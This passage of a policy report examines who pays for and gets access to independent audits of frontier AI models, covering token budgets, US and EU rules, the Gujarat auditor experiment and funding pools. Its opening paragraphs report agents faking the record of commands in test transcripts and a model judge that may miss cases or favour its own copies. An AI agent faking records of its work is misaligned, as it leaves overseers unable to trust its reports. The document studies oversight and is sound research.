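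In the terms of the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol was a cheap judge, and people could have measured its error by reading a random sample of transcripts. But reading 50 transcripts at 250 hours each would take about six working years and cost $1.25 million at $100 an hour, three times as much as the credits. Reading short random extracts would take less time, but the team found extracts hard to interpret without much context. Some of their counts are therefore best read as minimums. For example, a sweep by GPT-5.6 Sol found 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked the record of a command, about 7% of the total, but the team knew of several cases it had missed.

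A model from another company would have been less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots or to favour its copies. But using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning, and OpenAI limited how much of that reasoning could be quoted even in the final report.

### How free tokens can still mean a smaller budget

Most testers get much less cooperation than METR did in August. In July, some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often have to share a single access point, and its rate limit stops them from running large evaluations in the time they have. Rising compute costs also make testing harder.

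The number of tokens an auditor can use is

usable tokens = min(money ÷ price per token, rate limit × time)

When tokens are free, the first term has no limit, so only the second limits how much she can measure. Suppose the reference model's developer offers four teams free access for five days, and they equally share a capacity of 2 million tokens per minute. Each team gets 500,000 tokens per minute, or 3.6 billion in total. The evaluation of 78 cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, needs up to 39 billion. That would take up to 54 days at this rate, or up to 16 hours at the initial rate limit OpenAI gave METR.

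The 3.6 billion tokens represent $5,000 of compute. The auditor is therefore in the same position as one who had $5,000 to spend on a $54,000 evaluation, except that she can't fix it by raising more money. She has to give up some of the same things:

| How she uses 3.6 billion tokens | What she loses |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts per task, 4.6 million tokens each | The longest tasks, such as AISI's *The Last Ones* |
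| One attempt per task, 46 million tokens each | Any measure of how consistent the model is, and most of the chance to see a rare behaviour |
| Ten attempts at 7 or 8 tasks, 46 million tokens each | Any reliable estimate for other tasks of the same kind |

She also can't start again if a bug in the test environment spoils the first three days. She can't try a second scaffold either, although a better one can raise a model's score a great deal.

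A rate limit can be reasonable, since a developer preparing a release also needs its chips for other work. But a published result should include the rate limit, the number of days the test lasted, and the token budget per attempt. Otherwise a reader may mistake a short test for a thorough one, especially if the developer says only that outsiders had free access.

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face attack that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. That attack happened during an internal test. Testing earlier would give auditors more time, but they would need access to models that the developer may never release.

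### What no customer can buy

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model. The other audit methods in this report require more access than a provider's public interface normally gives outsiders.

| Measurement | What the auditor needs | Available to an ordinary customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | To send prompts and run the model as an agent | Yes, for a released model with its safeguards on |
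| Mechanistic analysis | Activations and a way to overwrite them; gradients for attribution patching | No |
| Weight-space sampling | Weights, gradients and a sample of suitable text | No |
| Influence estimation | Gradients and the candidate training documents; for some methods, the optimiser's saved state | No |

Access to a model limits who can audit it more than the price of compute does. Attribution patching costs less than a cent and a basic weight-space estimate about $1,100, but an auditor with $1 million still can't run either if the developer keeps the weights private. If the weights are public, she can do the mechanistic analysis and the sampling on rented chips, but she also needs the training documents to trace an answer to its sources.

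A developer could protect the weights by running the auditor's code on its own machines and returning only the results. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model, or check that it did. The higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are for this kind of check.

The European Union goes furthest towards opening this kind of access. Companies that sign its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must have qualified independent evaluators assess their general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety measures. Activations and gradients would be enough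 for much of the mechanistic analysis in this report, though not for activation patching.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often because so few specialists are available. A developer and an evaluator might also disagree about whether five days on a shared access point is "adequate". Industry lobbyists objected to a draft under which developers would have given evaluators compute budgets, engineering help and sufficient time on request, arguing that it went far beyond existing practice.

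Stan contrasts OpenAI's support for the METR inquiry with the EU's appointment of 60 independent experts in June 2026. Experts appointed by a public body may depend less on a developer's goodwill, but they would still need compute and access to the model to measure it.

### What American rules require

The United States has a voluntary agreement and a growing set of state laws. Where these cover payment for audits, the developer is mostly expected or allowed to pay.

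| Rule | Who has to have an outside audit | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by voluntary commitment | The companies hire their own |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The assessed company may pay "reasonable market rates", but not according to the result |
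| California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws | Nobody | Not applicable |

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, keeps the country on a path of self-regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later gets to examine.

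Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The Act has no provision for the auditor's compute.

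The auditor may not need to run the model, because the audit covers compliance. She has to report whether the developer wrote and followed a safety framework, published the required documents and set up proper internal controls, and she could do all of this from documents and interviews. A developer might promise particular tests in its framework, and a careful auditor might repeat them, but the Act doesn't require her to. A thorough audit under the Act could therefore still produce no audit-grade measurement of the model.

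The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year need an audit. Pretraining the reference model takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% below the threshold, so about $7 million of further training would make it a frontier model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations and would not qualify. The company would still need an annual audit if it had trained even one frontier model, but the audit would concern how the company treats its frontier models.

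A developer that skips its audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine is no higher than the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, so it gives developers little reason to pay for a deep audit, although the risk of bad publicity might persuade them to.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant keeps its finances from influencing its judgement, and recognised organisations must report relevant changes in their funding sources every year. The framework is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence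 Safety Risks*), so developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. They have some incentive to do so, because a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard if someone later sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, so a bill could follow in early 2027. Licensing can keep out unqualified auditors and penalise those who hide a conflict of interest, but a licensed auditor still needs a developer's permission to see gradients.

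Illinois also charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and Cooley notes that New York does the same under its own law. The companies therefore already pay for part of their public oversight, and they can't withhold the fee if they dislike an official's findings. The Illinois fee covers only administration, however, and each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor.

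## Who should pay for audit-grade measurement?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A $5 million measurement would cost about 0.05% of that, or a little over an hour's spending. The largest developers can afford thorough audits. It is harder to decide whether they should pay for them, and who should control the money if they do.

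### The case for charging developers

A developer decides how capable a model to build and when to release it, and earns the revenue. If it also has to pay to find out how dangerous the model is, it will take that cost into account, as a factory does when it pays for tests of its wastewater. The developer can also probably supply the compute for much less than an outsider would pay at list prices.

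Left to itself, though, a developer will buy too little measurement, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a $5 million audit is worth $2 million to the developer in avoided lawsuits, $100,000 to each of 200 business customers, and $30 million to people who might be harmed if criminals used the model for cyberattacks. The audit is worth $52 million in total, but no single buyer would pay $5 million for it. Fifty customers could share the cost, but each would rather let the others pay and read the published result for free. Economists call a published result like this a public good, and the usual solutions are to make somebody buy it or to fund it through compulsory contributions.

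If every developer has to buy its own audit, the smallest ones pay the largest share of their revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $17 billion. A $1 million audit would be 0.006% of that, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that took in $5 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products. Exempting them is risky, since a small company can also release a dangerous model. A levy on compute spending avoids the need for an exemption. At a rate of 0.05%, Anthropic would pay $5 million for the quarter, and a company that spent $10 million on compute would pay $5,000. The common fund would cover the rest of the smaller company's audit.

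### How the payer shapes the result

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report makes her 30 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, that report costs her $1.5 million on average. If she softens it, she has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $10 million, an expected cost of $500,000. She is therefore $1 million better off, on average, if she softens the report. If somebody else assigned her clients, she would no longer risk losing the contract over a harsh report. If a second team rechecked one audit in five and always noticed a softened report, the expected cost of softening would rise to at least $2 million.

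The payer can also influence the result without dishonesty. Suppose one auditor offers to run 78 cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, for $54,000 in compute, and another would stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, for $2,700. Both would truthfully report what they measured, but a developer free to choose has reason to prefer the weaker test, because it costs less and will tend to make the model look less dangerous.

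### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

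The state already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

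| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Auditors' readings compared with rechecks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer readings within the limit at the plants assigned to them, so the improvement can't have come only from selecting more honest auditors.

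Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Their policy report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results for another change, which doubled government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The team attributes this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

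The experiment tested a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when those payments began, though they didn't randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Without an adequate fee, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

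Rechecking an audit should be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can save a model and let a second team repeat the same tests. Repeating a fifth of the $54,000 evaluation would cost about $11,000 and would expose an auditor who had skipped runs or misreported results. The second team could discover that the original test was too weak only if it were allowed to use a stronger one.

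Random assignment would be harder for AI audits because there are few organisations to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI safety full-time, mostly at a handful of organisations with different specialities. Some kinds of audit might have only one or two qualified teams. The researchers in Gujarat also raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy.

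### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Independence | Adequacy | Speed | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which hires its auditor | Weak, because the developer can switch auditors | As much as the developer chooses to buy | Fast | Heaviest for small developers, relative to revenue |
| Developers, through a pool that assigns auditors | Strong if they can't withhold their money | Large if the levy follows compute or revenue | Slow to set up, fast afterwards | Can rise with a developer's size |
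| Taxpayers, through a public body | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Depends on the government's budget | Hiring and contracting can be slow | Falls on the public |
| Donors | Free of developers' money, but may still need their goodwill | Usually small and uncertain | Fast | Little for developers |
| Insurers or customers | Good for the losses they would bear | Poor for harm to everyone else | Depends on demand that is only beginning to form | Passed on through premiums and prices |

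Letting developers hire their own auditors is quick, and it lets auditors compete. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a market of licensed organisations that check AI systems against government safety standards. Developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition could produce better methods at lower prices, but in Gujarat, where licensed auditors also competed for business, prices fell below the cost of doing the work.

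Credit ratings show the same problem in finance. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and says it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. AI audits may be even more vulnerable, because investors eventually find out which bonds default, while a lenient AI auditor could keep a good reputation for years if AI catastrophes are rare.

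Audit-grade measurement is a public good, which is a reason to fund it publicly, and a public body can refuse developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* recommends using federally funded research centres to test models' cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks. The centres could not take money from the developers whose models they test. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. A public body may still lack access to models, because the American testing framework is voluntary and developers could decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble. Politicians can also cut its budget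 or press it for the findings they want.

Donors can pay for work that nobody else would buy, such as testing a new audit method or investigating a risk before any law covers it. They can also decide within days. But they can't force a developer to open its model to auditors, and their own interests influence which risks get attention. Donations suit research and urgent investigations better than audits that every developer must have each year.

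Insurers have a reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage suggests insurers could require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on their models. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and the model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the insurer's is only $1 million. An insurer would pay for much less measurement of catastrophic risks than society needs, or exclude those risks from the policy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions.

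Business customers could also refuse to buy unaudited models. They would mostly pay to learn whether a model does their work reliably, and would have less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone attack another company. A government buying AI for its own use can demand broader tests, because it is also responsible for the safety of people outside the contract.

Brundage and colleagues describe all these funding sources without recommending one, though they consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may become rubber stamps. They say evidence on the alternatives is limited and call for research. Their caution is reasonable, but companies are already choosing auditors under the White House accord, so waiting for better evidence means keeping the arrangement that did badly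 in Gujarat.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a pool for the United States. Developers would opt in to a system of fees, and a federal clearinghouse would use the money to support accredited private auditors and decide which of them audits which developer. The memo makes four recommendations:

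- create the clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of audit firms;
- accredit auditors against clear minimum standards;
- provide lasting funding so that new firms can enter the market;
- have the clearinghouse assign audits, to keep developers from influencing their auditors.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare this with cars, aircraft and medicines, whose manufacturers can't simply certify their own products. They write that AI safety claims still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors the developers choose. This is an exaggeration, since public institutes and donor-funded groups also test models.

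They rely on private auditors because they expect federal agencies to become less capable of neutral technical oversight. They say recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the agencies' independence and expertise and made the agencies more open to partisan influence. But that influence could also reach a federal clearinghouse, especially if its officials could choose who audits whom. Drawing auditors at random under published rules would give officials less opportunity to favour anyone.

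The results from Gujarat support assigning auditors centrally more than accrediting them, because the state already had accreditation when its auditors were misreporting. Government oversight of audit firms could help if it included random rechecks. New entrants matter because random assignment offers little protection when only one team can do the work.

The weakest part of the proposal is that developers would opt in. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out, and each one that leaves raises the cost for the others. If four developers split a $40 million budget equally, each pays $10 million, but if one leaves, the rest pay $13.3 million each. The government could make the fee compulsory, or offer members something worth more than the fee, such as legal protection or access to public contracts. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google DeepMind's chief executive,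 Demis Hassabis, published a plan in July 2026 that would begin with voluntary testing and later require it before a model is released in the United States.

A non-profit could run the pool instead of a government agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independent one, partly because competitors that pool their money can run into antitrust law. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran.

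A compulsory levy could raise enough for most audits. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's compute budget would raise about $40 million a year at its current rate of spending. That would cover the research-centre plan, which costs $20–50 million a year, except near the top of that range. Alternatively, it would pay for about 740 cyber evaluations at $54,000 each. A year's levy wouldn't pay for one exact retraining of the reference model, which costs $174 million.

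Even a well-funded pool can commission the wrong audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep all industry money out of standard-setting and spend it on testing infrastructure that every evaluator can share.

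### Fees in accounting, medicine and nuclear power

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to supervise the firms that audit American public companies. Most of the board's money comes from a fee that public companies must pay, broadly in proportion to their market value. A company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the fee. But the fee funds only the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The accounting fee comes from thousands of companies, so losing one hardly affects the board's budget. An AI regulator funded this way would get most of its money from a few developers, and each could do it serious damage by delaying payment or lobbying for a lower fee.

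Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. The money allowed it to hire more reviewers and shorten waiting times. Companies don't choose their reviewers, but the FDA negotiates the terms of the fee programme with the industry before each five-year renewal. An agency can therefore come to depend on industry money even if no individual reviewer does. Unlike American AI evaluators, the FDA also has the power to keep a new product off the market until it approves it.

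The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees, and it bills applicants roughly $300 an hour for its staff's time. If a reactor design needs more scrutiny, the applicant pays more and the regulator doesn't have to settle for a quicker review. The fees can be hard on new companies, and in 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. Reactor reviews can last for years, while an AI audit may have to finish in the weeks before a release.

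AI auditors need something like the nuclear arrangement for compute. An auditor who pays for tokens out of a flat fee earns more by stopping attempts early. A pool could pay her a fixed fee for her work and reimburse the compute separately, up to a budget agreed in advance, so that she would have no financial reason to choose the weaker test.

### Cash, credits or access to machines

Cash gives an auditor the widest choice. She can hire experts, rent chips or pay for another company's model to analyse the results. But cash alone doesn't give her access to a private model's internals.

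Credits from a developer pay only for that developer's models, which can distort an auditor's choice of method. If model calls are free but experts cost $100 an hour, she will be tempted to use a model as the judge and skip the expert labels that would correct it. The developer also decides whether to give her more credits when she needs a longer test to follow up on an early result.

An auditor with access to the developer's machines can run tests that need the model's internals, but the developer may see what she runs and can make her wait for chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. When chips are this scarce, a developer has a strong reason to put its own work ahead of an auditor's.

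An auditor has the most freedom to choose an expensive test when she has cash from a pooled fund and the right to spend it on the developer's machines at a price and speed fixed in advance. With $109,000, she could then run two full cyber evaluations, or one evaluation and a feature dictionary for one layer. Credits would cover the evaluations but not the dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that developers commit to several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or the access.

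A developer's wealth is a good reason to charge it for the audit, but it doesn't settle who should control the money. Companies pay taxes that fund the courts without choosing the judges in their cases. The difference in size between a developer and its auditor makes separate control more important. Anthropic would hardly notice spending or saving $5 million on an audit. A small audit firm might have to lay off most of its staff if it lost the contract, and its auditors would know that when they chose their tests.
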